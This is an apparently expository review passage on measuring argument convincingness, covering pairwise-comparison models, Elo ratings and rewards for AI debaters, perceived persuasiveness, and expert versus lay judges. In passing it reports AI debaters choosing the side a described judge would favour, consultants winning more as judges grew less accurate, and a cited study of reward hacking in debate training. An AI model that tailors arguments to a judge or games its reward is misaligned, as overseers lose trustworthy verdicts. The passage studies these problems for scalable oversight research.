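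With clean labels, the new method was no more accurate than the older classifier, though a slower version with more tuning reached 0.80. With noisy labels, the new method was seven percentage points more accurate. Rankings improved more, but the third row shows that most of this improvement came from modelling the choices directly, not from the Gaussian process. The 2016 methods had instead learned to predict PageRank scores. The tests also used a PageRank ranking as the correct answer, so the correlations measure agreement with a method that Simpson and Gurevych criticise.

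### Choosing which pairs to compare

When there are too many pairs to compare, researchers choose a sample. Gienapp and colleagues divide the arguments into equal groups and arrange the groups in a ring. Judges compare each argument with every other argument in its own group and in the two neighbouring groups. With 32 arguments in eight groups of four, judges compare each argument with 11 others, which makes 176 comparisons instead of the 496 needed to cover every pair. Every argument gets the same number of comparisons, and the ring connects them all, so the Bradley–Terry model can place them on one scale.

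They tested this on 20 topics from UKPConvArg1, where five workers had judged every pair, so a topic with 32 arguments had 2,480 judgements. They used the Bradley–Terry ranking from all 2,480 as the standard. One judgement on each of the 176 pairs, or 7% of the total, gave a ranking that correlated with this standard at 0.82. With larger groups and 368 judgements, about 15% of the total, the correlation was 0.92.

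The correlation also depended on how they divided a fixed number of judgements among pairs. It fell from 0.92 to 0.86 when they used 368 judgements to ask four workers about each of 92 pairs instead of covering more pairs. Judging a new pair therefore usually helps recover the crowd's ranking more than judging an old pair again.

The savings of up to 93% that Gienapp and colleagues report combine two reductions. In their own dataset, leaving out pairs saved about two thirds of the work, and the rest of the saving came from asking one worker per pair instead of five.

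Another approach, active learning, chooses each new pair based on earlier answers. Simpson and Gurevych simulated it by starting with two random pairs and repeatedly adding the two whose outcomes their model predicted with the least certainty. After 100 labels, the model predicted 70% of preferences correctly, which neither of the 2016 methods achieved with 400. Training on more than 16,000 noisy labels raised the accuracy only to 77%. Gienapp and colleagues preferred a fixed design because pairs chosen to suit one model are less useful for other purposes, and because it is hard to have many crowd workers working in parallel if each new pair depends on earlier answers.

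### What an average conceals

Suppose 60% of judges always prefer an argument that cites statistics, and 40% always prefer one that tells a personal story. The statistical argument wins 60% of comparisons. It would also win 60% if every judge found the two arguments almost equal and chose the statistical one slightly more often. The Bradley–Terry model gives each argument the same strength in both cases.

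The difference matters when the mix of judges changes. If 60% of the next crowd prefer stories, the ranking reverses, even though nobody has changed their mind. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need to ask the same people again or check whether the people who disagree on one pair also disagree on similar ones. They could then estimate separate strengths for each group, but they would need more comparisons and would still have to decide whose ranking to use.

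Most methods described so far treat disagreement as error. Simpson and Gurevych model it as random noise. Toledo and colleagues trained their programs only on pairs with at least 70% agreement, which removes many of the pairs where two groups might have opposing standards. The cheapest design of Gienapp and colleagues uses only one worker per pair, so researchers can't see disagreement on any pair.

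### Ratings for debaters

Experimenters use similar arithmetic to measure how good a debater is at winning verdicts. The simplest measure is win rate. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have the two debaters swap answers and average the results. They also show each transcript to the model judge twice, with the debaters in opposite positions, because model judges can favour one position over the other.

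A win rate depends on the opponents, so researchers often convert win rates into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The expected win rate of a debater with rating R₁ against one with rating R₂ is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

The Elo system is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, where a debater rated R has a strength of 10^(R/400). A debater rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win ten times for each loss. In the example at the start of this section, A's 3.5-to-1 advantage over C is worth about 218 points. Chess organisations update ratings after games, but Khan and colleagues calculated all the ratings together to best fit the observed win rates. Their 20 debaters competed in a Swiss-style tournament, in which each met four opponents instead of all nineteen.

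The format of a debate can affect the rating too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four AI models debated moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the sequential format, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying and had the last word, and the judge significantly favoured the second debater. Ratings from that format are fair only if each debater goes first and second equally often.

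Carro and colleagues also compared debate verdicts with pairwise judgements of individual arguments. The models won more debates when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own position, it rated the arguments against that position as better. Whether a debater scores higher when defending its own position can therefore depend on whether the judge decides debates or compares individual arguments.

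Elo ratings, like win rates, can be calculated without an answer key, so researchers who want to know whether being right helps a debater have to add one. Khan and colleagues calculated two further ratings for each model, one for when it defended the correct answer and one for when it defended the wrong answer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also uses separate Elo ratings for persuasion, based on wins, and for truth, based on how accurately a pair of debating strategies answers questions.

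### Votes as a reward

To train a debater, developers need a reward for each debate, not a rating calculated from many. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human judge. One debater, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges eight times whether Alice should win. Her reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If she gets six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25.

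Before any penalties, the two rewards add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting 0.5 from each would turn it into the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, without changing either debater's incentives. The share of votes also gives more information than a majority decision, which would reward Alice equally for winning 5 to 3 and 8 to 0. All eight votes come from the same model, so a 4–4 split shows one judge's uncertainty rather than disagreement between judges. Kenton and colleagues also subtract penalties for breaking the format or exceeding word limits, so the final rewards don't always add up to 1.

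Neither r nor 1 − r includes a term for whether an answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues have the correct answer to every problem, but in debate training they use it only to measure accuracy. If every entry in their answer key were wrong, Alice's and Bob's rewards would not change. For comparison, they train another model with a reward of 1 for matching the answer key and 0 otherwise. Developers can use that reward only where they already have the correct answer.

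Win rates have the same limitation. If two copies of a model debate each other and swap sides, their average win rate is 50%, whether the judge chooses the correct answer every time or never.

A debate reward can favour truth only if being right makes a debater more likely to win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if the debater who answers the questions is correct on almost all of them at every equilibrium, meaning whenever neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. The reward still comes from human judgement. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) starts from the idea that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments, and looks for rules that turn this advantage into a win.

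The measured link between winning and judge accuracy varies with the protocol. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debater models with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Debaters with higher Elo ratings tended to produce more accurate verdicts, but the effect was small. In consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues found that the judge became less accurate as consultants won more often.

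## What does "more convincing" measure?

In UKPConvArg1, workers judged the same death toll differently in two pairs. The comment about 112,000 deaths beat the one about rich children, and one worker liked it for using statistics. It lost to a longer comment, which says that physical education keeps children healthy and teaches them teamwork. In that pair, one worker complained that the comment about deaths "only has one fact", and another stopped reading at the misspelling "cuhz".

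A convincingness judgement compares two arguments, so the features that make one win depend on what the other lacks. Researchers have tried to find out what judges respond to by reading the reasons judges give for their choices, and by altering an argument to see whether the choice changes.

### The reasons judges give

Habernal and Gurevych read 200 of the explanations that workers had written for their choices. The workers very often praised an argument for giving reasons, examples or facts. One preferred an argument because it cited an outside source, "which can be more credible than opinion". Others mentioned logic, morality or a lack of maturity.

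For a larger analysis, Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *What makes a convincing argument?*, split the workers' reasons into about 70,000 separate points and selected 26,000 to classify. Five new workers read each point, without seeing the arguments, and answered a series of questions that led to a category. The researchers had based the categories on the reasons themselves rather than on a theory of good argument. After cleaning, they had 9,111 pairs with at least one of 17 labels, and about half had only one.

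| Concern | Strengths of the preferred argument | Flaws of the other argument |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and reasoning | More detail, facts or examples, or better reasoning; considers other views; more credible or confident; well thought through | No credible evidence; too little reasoning; irrelevant reasons |
| Language and tone | Clear and well written | Abusive; poor grammar, humour or sarcasm; hard to follow |
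| Relevance and substance | Stays on topic | Off topic; only an opinion or a rant; nonsense; weak or vague |
| Other | Makes the reader think | |

Habernal and Gurevych grouped the flaws this way themselves. The strengths are harder to divide, since "credible or confident" mixes evidence with tone.

By far the most common label is for preferred arguments that have more details, facts or examples, more reasons, or better reasoning. The label covers an argument with five weak reasons as well as one with a single good reason, so its frequency doesn't show whether judges care about quantity or quality.

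The flaws are more evenly spread. In 3,710 pairs, exactly one label described what was wrong with the losing argument. The losing argument was off topic, nonsense or not really an argument in 45% of these pairs, poor in evidence or reasoning in 32%, and poor in language or presentation in 23%. These proportions reflect the debate portals the comments came from, where rants are common. Two fluent debaters would rarely make arguments with such obvious flaws, so a judge would have to rely on finer differences.

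The cleaning also made the reasons look more orderly than they were. The researchers removed 3,790 points, about a fifth of those left at that stage, because they conflicted with points about the same argument in another pair. For example, one worker might call an argument on topic and another call it off topic. Some of these conflicts must have been mistakes, but others may have been reasonable, because a comment can seem well supported next to a rant and poorly supported next to a full paragraph.

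To check the labels, Habernal and Gurevych showed workers argument pairs with two sets of labels, the real set and one with some labels replaced at random. On 235 pairs, workers identified the real set 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the labels describe differences that other readers can recognise.

The differences workers cited may not be the ones that caused their choices. Workers were instructed to be objective, so someone who disliked a comment's politics had a reason to mention its grammar instead. A more reliable test is to change one feature of an argument and see whether people choose differently.

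### Length

In UKPConvArg1, the longer argument won about three quarters of the cleaned pairs. *Persuasion Index* describes one possible reason, a "length-is-strength" rule of thumb. Readers with little at stake in a question may take the number of reasons as a sign of a strong case, without examining each one. The crowd workers fit this description well, since they earned a few cents per judgement and most had no view on the topic.

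Annotators may also have preferred longer arguments because the extra words added something useful. Neither UKPConvArg1 nor the IBM collection varies length while keeping the content the same, so they can't show how much of the preference is for length itself.

### Emotion

Chen and Eger ran an experiment of this kind on emotion. They began with 250 pairs of arguments, 50 from each of five sources in English or German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of a question, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be less emotional and the neutral one to be more emotional, while keeping their content. Three crowd workers rated how closely each of 50 rewrites matched its original, and the average rating was 4.5 out of 5.

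Judges then compared four versions of each pair: the two originals, the two rewrites, and each rewrite with the other argument's original. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite. If they had, they would have seen that only the tone differed, and might have answered according to their views on whether emotion should count. Chen and Eger checked whether each judge's choice changed between the original pair and the altered ones.

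In 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments, it didn't change. When it did change, the direction depended on the source:

- In parliamentary debates from Britain and Germany, emotion made an argument more convincing more often than it made it less convincing, by an average of eight percentage points.
- In arguments from an online portal, emotion helped in about 18% of cases and hurt in about 18%.
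- In a German collection of arguments on health, law, finance and politics, emotion helped in 14% of cases and hurt in 30%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics call for more factual evidence.

Some of these changes are probably noise, since people sometimes give different answers when they judge the same pair twice. Noise doesn't cancel out in this design. If a judge first prefers the emotional argument and then randomly changes her mind when she sees the calmer rewrite, the method counts the change as a case where emotion helps. If she first prefers the neutral argument, the same random change counts as a case where emotion hurts. A source whose emotional arguments usually win the original comparison will therefore seem to show that emotion helps, even if tone makes no difference. Asking people to judge some unaltered pairs twice would show how large this problem is.

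The design also treats all emotions alike. Chen and Eger cite Greschner and Klinger, who found that joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. Such opposite effects could cancel out in an overall figure. Chen and Eger's results suggest that changing an argument's tone usually doesn't change a judge's choice, but they are weaker evidence of the direction of the effect.

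### The judge's own views

Judges also differ from each other. Lukin and colleagues showed in 2017 that an audience's personality and prior stance affect how persuasive an argument is. Simpson and Gurevych note, however, that Lukin and colleagues could not predict changes of belief very accurately. Chen and Eger report that information about the audience improved the predictions most for emotional arguments. Durmus and Cardie, who collected the votes from debate.org, concluded that voters' political and religious ideology affected persuasion more than the debaters' use of language did.

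Pairing arguments from the same side doesn't entirely remove the influence of a judge's own views. Some of the topics in UKPConvArg1, such as Christianity or atheism, concern beliefs that Habernal and Gurevych admit are hard to put aside. In the reasons workers gave, they also saw signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing beliefs. One worker wrote that one argument discussed both viewpoints while the other chose a side, which could be praise for either argument, depending on the reader.

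A prior belief can also make a judgement better. Someone who knows roughly how many people die each year, and from what, should find the claim about 112,000 deaths less convincing than a reader who doesn't. Her judgement depends on her prior belief just as a partisan's does, and researchers can't tell the two apart from the comparison data without also knowing whether the belief was correct.

### Perceived persuasiveness and belief change

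A judge can call an argument convincing without changing her mind. This matters to health campaigners, who often test several versions of an anti-smoking advertisement by asking members of the target audience how persuasive each one is, then broadcast the version with the highest rating. These ratings measure what is known as perceived persuasiveness, and the method works only if the messages people rate as more persuasive also change their attitudes or behaviour more.

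In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, reviewed 151 comparisons in which earlier studies had measured both the perceived persuasiveness and the actual effectiveness of two messages. The message rated more persuasive was the more effective one in 58% of comparisons, which was not significantly different from chance. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 50% and 66%. The ratings might therefore be useless or modestly helpful for predicting which message is more effective.

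Several researchers defended the ratings. Cappella replied in the same year that they are a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness, while Noar, Barker and Yzer pointed to how much studies in the field differ in measures and designs. An older meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), had already found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual effectiveness across 40 cases, and concluded that the ratings are valuable for developing campaigns.

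O'Keefe answers that these correlations compare people, while a campaign needs to compare messages. In an invented example of how the two can differ, six people each read one of two messages, rate how persuasive it is, and shift their opinions some number of points towards its conclusion.

| | Ratings by its three readers | Their changes of belief | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
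| Message A | 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Message B | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 4 |

Across the six readers, ratings and changes of belief correlate at 0.83. Readers who gave higher ratings generally changed their minds more, perhaps because they were already more open to persuasion. But message A has the higher average rating, while message B changed beliefs more. A campaigner who relied on the ratings would choose the wrong message, even though the correlation is twice as strong as the one in the meta-analysis.

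O'Keefe is right that a correlation across people can't settle the question. Like the campaigner, someone who uses convincingness judgements to choose between two arguments needs to know which argument is better, not which reader is easier to persuade.

The same difficulty limits *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, which tests whether finding a message persuasive leads people to change their minds, or whether changing their minds leads them to call the message persuasive. In two datasets on messages that appeal to fear, with 202 and 204 people, statistical modelling favoured the first explanation. But the data came from a single point in time, which makes it hard to establish what came first. Even if finding a message persuasive does lead a reader to change their mind, the higher-rated of two messages wouldn't necessarily change more minds.

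The ratings also depend on how people interpret the question. According to *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), people who rate a message's effectiveness judge both its impact and its attributes, and their answers vary with whom the question asks about. The same applies to comparisons of arguments, since some studies ask which argument most people would prefer and others ask which one the judge prefers.

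The ratings may also predict so poorly because the way a message is designed has little effect on its persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to present both sides. On average, each choice made only a small difference.

When two messages are almost equally effective, an experiment may pick the wrong one as better. Suppose one message is better by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 100 people read each. The better message will come out ahead in only about 76% of such experiments, so even raters who always knew which message was better would agree with the experiments only that often. O'Keefe's 58% may therefore understate how good the ratings are. But if most alternatives hardly differ in effect, a campaign gains very little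 by choosing the better one.

These studies mostly concern health messages, which aim to change what people do. Arguments about a disputed question are a different kind of text, and comparing two of them is a different task from rating one advertisement, so the gap between perceived and actual persuasiveness could be larger or smaller for arguments.

### Winning, quality and belief in debates

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, collected several kinds of judgement about the same debates. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns. Five people who didn't know which debater was the model read each debate and said who had won. They also scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality, and gave their position on the motion before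 and after reading.

The model won 51.2% of the judgements, which is too close to half to show that either side was better. It ranked sixth among the 21 debaters by average quality score. It generally scored higher than the human debaters on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as they did on most aspects of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality.

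The win rate matches the scores for substance better than the scores for presentation. Raters found the model clearer and more confident than its opponents, but it won no more often than they did. This is mild evidence that presentation alone can't beat experienced debaters. Presentation could still have helped the model make up for a weakness that the scores missed.

The raters' own positions tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued for it. So winning and belief change went together in these debates, unlike in many of the message comparisons that O'Keefe reviewed. The better case may have changed people's minds. But each rater gave both answers, and someone who had just named a winner may have wanted her final position to match. Asking some people only for a winner and others only for their positions would avoid this problem.

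Debate wins and pairwise comparisons gave opposite results in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). The AI debaters won more often when they defended positions they already favoured, but the arguments they wrote against those positions were rated higher in pairwise comparisons. Both judges were AI models, Claude 3.5 Haiku for the debates and GPT-5-chat for the comparisons.

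Carro and colleagues asked four models 300 questions to find out which positions each model favoured. Some were questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, and others were moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times, took the most common answer as the model's belief, and then asked again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. The models then debated each other on these questions. In a separate test, each model acted as a consultant.

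The models did better in both debate and consultancy when they defended their own positions. But in the pairwise comparisons, arguments against those positions did better, especially on clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues suggest that a model may write a more elaborate argument when it defends a position it doesn't hold. They take the debate results to support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

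A simpler explanation for the debate results is that the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. The four debaters agreed on some kinds of question. For instance, whenever obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, they put the law first. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does the same, it will tend to favour the law-abiding side whichever debater defends it, and every debater will seem more persuasive when arguing for its own position. Carro and colleagues told the judge to be objective, but they acknowledge that a judge's prior beliefs can affect its decisions.

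The conflict between the two measures is also hard to interpret because both the judge and the format differed. GPT-5-chat judged the comparisons, where nobody had attacked the arguments, while a different model judged the debates, where an opponent had. Having GPT-5-chat judge the debates as well would show whether the format or the judge made the difference.

People might have judged either task differently. Chen and Eger asked 11 older language models to compare the arguments their human judges had compared. Like the people, most of the models made the same choice in more than half of cases when the emotion changed. But the models' individual choices matched the human majority poorly, scoring between 0.32 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing among the three options would score about 0.33.

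Carro and colleagues also described to the models a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own position, then let them choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favour. The win rate of a debater that does this partly measures how well it predicts the judge's opinions.

### Convincing arguments and true ones

A convincingness judgement is a fair measure of which of two arguments a particular group of readers prefers when asked a particular question. There is some evidence that it also reflects argument quality. The reasons people give for their judgements often concern evidence and reasoning, and Simpson and Gurevych cite a finding that pairwise judgements correlate with quality ratings derived from argumentation theory. These judgements are a less reliable guide to which argument will change more minds.

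None of these studies can show whether "more convincing" measures truth. Habernal and Gurevych told their workers not to judge truth, Carro and colleagues chose questions without agreed answers, and the health studies measured attitudes and behaviour. *Persuasion Index* scores 15 dimensions of persuasive language, including how much evidence a text appears to offer, but states that the scores don't determine whether a claim is true.

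Even a strong preference for evidence leaves the question open. Suppose a judge reads one argument for the true answer to a question and one for a false answer. She always chooses the more detailed argument, and guesses if they are equally detailed. Let t be the share of arguments for true answers that are detailed, and f the share of arguments for false answers that are. She will choose the true answer with this probability:

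1/2 + (t − f)/2

Suppose a judge compares an argument for a true answer with one for a false answer, picks the detailed one, and guesses if both or neither are detailed. If 80% of arguments for true answers are detailed and only 40% of arguments for false ones are, she is right 70% of the time. If skilled advocates can add detail to either side, so that both shares are 90%, she is right 50% of the time. Her preference for detail and the reasons she would give for her choices are the same in both cases. Only the shares differ, and researchers can't estimate either share without knowing which answers are true.

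## Do expert judges choose differently from lay judges?

The crowd workers who compared comments about physical education were lay judges. One way to get better verdicts is to ask more qualified judges, but people can be qualified in different ways. In the invented debate about the supersonic aircraft, the side arguing for a test flight relied on how hard the engineering was and never answered a question about why passengers were on board.

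A judge trained in analysing arguments would notice that the difficulty of the engineering has little to do with what kind of flight it was. A judge trained in adjudication, such as a trial judge or debating adjudicator, would notice the unanswered question, and should have practice in setting her own opinions aside. An aviation historian would already know that the flight was commercial. She would give the right verdict even if both debaters argued badly, so we could learn little about the debate from her verdict.

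### Experts in argument

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, compared the crowd's choices in UKPConvArg1 with the ratings of three experts. The experts had scored 304 of the arguments one at a time, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), on 15 dimensions taken from argumentation theory. One dimension is overall quality, three are broad and correspond to logic, rhetoric and dialectic, and eleven are narrower.

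The experts had rated both arguments in 736 of the crowd's pairs. The correlations below would be 1 if the crowd always preferred the argument with the higher expert rating, and 0 if the crowd's preferences were unrelated to the expert ratings.

| Dimension | What the experts rated | Correlation with the crowd's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion | 0.59 |
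| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | Whether the argument persuades its audience | 0.59 |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | Whether it is acceptable to the audience, helps to reach agreement and rebuts counterarguments | 0.63 |
| Overall quality | The quality of the argument in total | 0.64 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that the experts' ratings favoured the crowd's choice in 82% of pairs. Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude that theory and practice largely match. The match would probably be weaker on a random sample of pairs, because Habernal and Gurevych had removed ties and contradictions from their dataset.

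Effectiveness was no better than cogency as a guide to what the crowd found convincing. This is odd, because effectiveness is supposed to measure persuasion and so should be the best guide. The experts may have struggled to tell the dimensions apart, a problem that Wachsmuth and colleagues also see in some of the narrower dimensions.

The experts' ratings also fit most of the reasons that workers gave. When workers called the losing argument abusive, the experts always rated it as less acceptable to an audience. The fit was weaker in the 115 pairs where workers said the losing argument had no credible evidence. This complaint correlated at only 0.49 with the experts' ratings of whether the argument's premises were believable. The two groups may have been judging different things, since a premise can be believable without a source and a cited figure can be wrong.

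A bigger difference is that the experts gave low ratings even to the arguments the crowd preferred. The arguments that workers praised as well thought through had the highest average for overall quality of any group, but that average was 1.79, below the middle of the scale. The crowd's pairwise choices couldn't have shown this, because they only record which of two arguments is more convincing.

Wachsmuth and colleagues then had crowd workers rate the same 304 arguments on the same 15 dimensions, with ten workers per argument. On overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha between the workers' average and the experts' average was 0.43, about as high as the agreement among experts. Results from only five workers were unstable, with one group of five reaching 0.43 and another 0.28.

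Agreement was lowest, at −0.17, on whether an argument rebuts enough counterarguments. The experts gave almost every argument a low score on this dimension, presumably because short comments seldom mention the other side, and a coefficient can't be high when the scores vary so little. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against lay judges of debates, who have to assess rebuttals all the time, and full debates would be a better test.

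### Trial judges and juries

In a criminal jury trial, an expert judge and a group of lay judges hear the same case. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) analysed questionnaires from trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Before the jury gave its verdict, the trial judge wrote down how he or she would have decided the case alone. The table covers 318 trials and counts half of the 28 hung juries as acquittals and half as convictions.

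| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 13% | 6% |
| Judge would convict | 19% | 62% |

Judge and jury agreed in 75% of trials in a study modelled on Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's, which had found 78% agreement across 3,576 trials in the 1950s. In most of the disagreements in both studies, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted.

Judges and juries seem to disagree mainly because juries demand more proof. Judges rated the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. At a rating of 4, they would have convicted 65% of defendants, while juries convicted about half. At a rating of 5, the figures were over 90% and nearly 80%. Both groups were more likely to convict when the evidence was stronger, and Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or complicated law caused the disagreements. Kalven and Zeisel also proposed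 that jurors feel free to act on values outside the law when the evidence is close, an explanation that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) revisited.

Someone judging a debate between two answers has no burden of proof to apply and picks whichever answer seems more likely. If trial judges and juries decide differently mostly because of how they apply the standard of proof, much of that difference should disappear in this kind of debate.

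The judges and juries differed in more than training. Each trial judge reached a hypothetical verdict alone, while eight or twelve jurors deliberated and reached the actual one. Agreement between judge and jury ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix, perhaps partly because different kinds of case go to trial in different places.

### How accurate are verdicts that agree?

Agreement between judge and jury doesn't show that either was right, since nobody knows the correct verdict in most trials. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, points out that a "correct" verdict can mean one that followed properly from the evidence in court or one that matched what the defendant actually did. If there is little evidence against a guilty defendant, the correct verdict is acquittal by the first standard and conviction by the second. Judges of debates face the same choice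 between saying who argued better and saying what is true.

Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the recent trials that didn't end in a hung jury. Because both convict most defendants, they would agree in 62% of trials by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.38. Lay annotators comparing arguments in the IBM studies agreed with each other about as well.

Spencer shows how much can be inferred from the 77%. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

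p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This equation has two solutions, 0.87 and 0.13, because the agreement rate would be the same whether the court was usually right or usually wrong. Spencer takes the higher figure. He argues that even 0.87 is probably too high, because judge and jury can make the same mistake, as when a lying witness fools them both.

In his more detailed models, trial judges are an estimated 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than juries, but the standard errors are 5 to 6 points, so there may be no difference. Gastwirth and Sinclair had earlier estimated a gap of 15 to 17 points from burglary and car theft trials in the 1950s. All of these estimates depend on statistical assumptions because the correct verdicts are unknown.

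### Experiments on sitting judges

Experimenters can avoid the problem by inventing cases in which some piece of information should make no difference, or in which the right inference follows from the figures. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors and found that all five affected their decisions. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than lay people to two of the errors. These were framing, in which the way options are described changes the choice, and the inverse fallacy, which confuses the chance of an accident given negligence with the chance of negligence given an accident.

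Many of the judges committed the inverse fallacy, confusing the chance of an accident given negligence with the chance of negligence given an accident. In one case, an accident was likely if a warehouse had been negligent, but negligence was so rare that it was still an unlikely explanation for the accident. Over 40% of the judges put the chance of negligence above 75%, and about as many correctly put it below 25%.

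*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) describes several later experiments. In one, municipal judges fined a nightclub three times as much when it was named Club 11,866, after its street address, as when it was named Club 58. In another, judges awarded eight times as much to a plaintiff who mentioned seeing a similar person win $415,300 on a television show.

The same researchers gave Florida trial judges three short puzzles for *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that most of the judges went with their first instinct on such puzzles.

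The experiment most relevant to debate tested whether judges can ignore inadmissible evidence. Arizona trial judges read about an alleged sexual assault, and 49% convicted the defendant. Another group read the same case with an added statement about the complainant's sexual habits, which Arizona law excludes. Most of this group ruled the statement inadmissible, yet only 20% convicted. Disregarding such evidence is a central part of a trial judge's job, but these judges could not reliably do it, and mock jurors also find it hard.

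Rachlinski and Wistrich add that judges don't seem to improve with experience or specialisation. They also warn that researchers tend to look for judges' failings, and that nobody knows how many real cases such errors affect. Wistrich is himself a federal magistrate judge.

Most of these experiments show that trial judges make mistakes. To show whether they make fewer than other people, an experiment has to give both groups the same materials. Spamann and Klöhn (2023) did so with 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* In the original experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, judges had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. The experimenters varied a weak but legally relevant precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant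 personal characteristics. The judges' decisions followed the defendant's characteristics and not the precedent, while the students' decisions followed the precedent and not the defendant's characteristics.

The students had legal training but no experience as judges, so this compares two kinds of expert. It does not support the idea that years of judging cases make people better at ignoring what is irrelevant. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the 31 judges were split across four versions of the case.

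Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude from a wider review that lay people mostly behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. This is compatible with the high agreement between judges and juries, because juries mainly decide what happened and leave the law to the judge. Judging a debate about a factual question is closer to the jury's task, so the agreement figures are probably a better guide to such debates than the experiments on legal reasoning.

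### Judges who know the subject

Subject knowledge helps a judge in two ways that are hard to separate. She may know the answer before the debate starts, and she may also follow the debate better, because she can check a step, spot an implausible claim or notice that a debater has left out something important. Only the second helps when the AI system knows more than she does.

Suppose an expert already knows the answers to 60% of the questions in an experiment and, relying on the debates, gets 70% of the rest right. Her overall accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. A lay judge who knows none of the answers but is right 75% of the time from the debates alone has lower overall accuracy. However, the lay judge is better on the questions that nobody can answer in advance, which are the ones scalable oversight is about.

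An expert told to judge only the arguments may still rely on what she already knows. The Arizona judges failed to ignore one statement that they had a legal duty to ignore, and an expert would have to ignore much of what she has learned in her career. It is safer to record her answer and her confidence before the debate, then look at the questions on which she was wrong or unsure. Another option is to ask about a text she can't see, as Michael and colleagues did with their science fiction stories, so that she can't answer from general knowledge.

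Strong prior beliefs can also work against an expert. If a debate multiplies the odds of the true answer by nine, a lay judge who began 50% sure of that answer ends 90% sure. An expert who began 95% sure of the wrong answer ends only 32% sure of the true one, and still gives the wrong verdict. Giving her prior belief that much weight is reasonable if her confidence is usually justified, but it makes her hard to correct when her confidence is misplaced.

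Mathematicians would presumably oversee an AI mathematician, and their partial knowledge of the subject could make debate work better. In Irving and colleagues' scheme, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach a point the judge can settle. A mathematician can settle more points than a lay judge can, so debates she judges could end sooner and depend on fewer steps.

### What a fair test would need

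A fair test would use debates on questions where the experimenters know the answers and the judges don't, and give the same debates to judges who differ only in training. Every judge would work alone, with the same instructions, time and pay. Experimenters can't randomly assign people to spend twenty years as a court judge, and people who choose such careers may differ from others in ability or patience. A more practical experiment would give a random half of a group a short course in analysing arguments or adjudicating debates, then compare the two halves.

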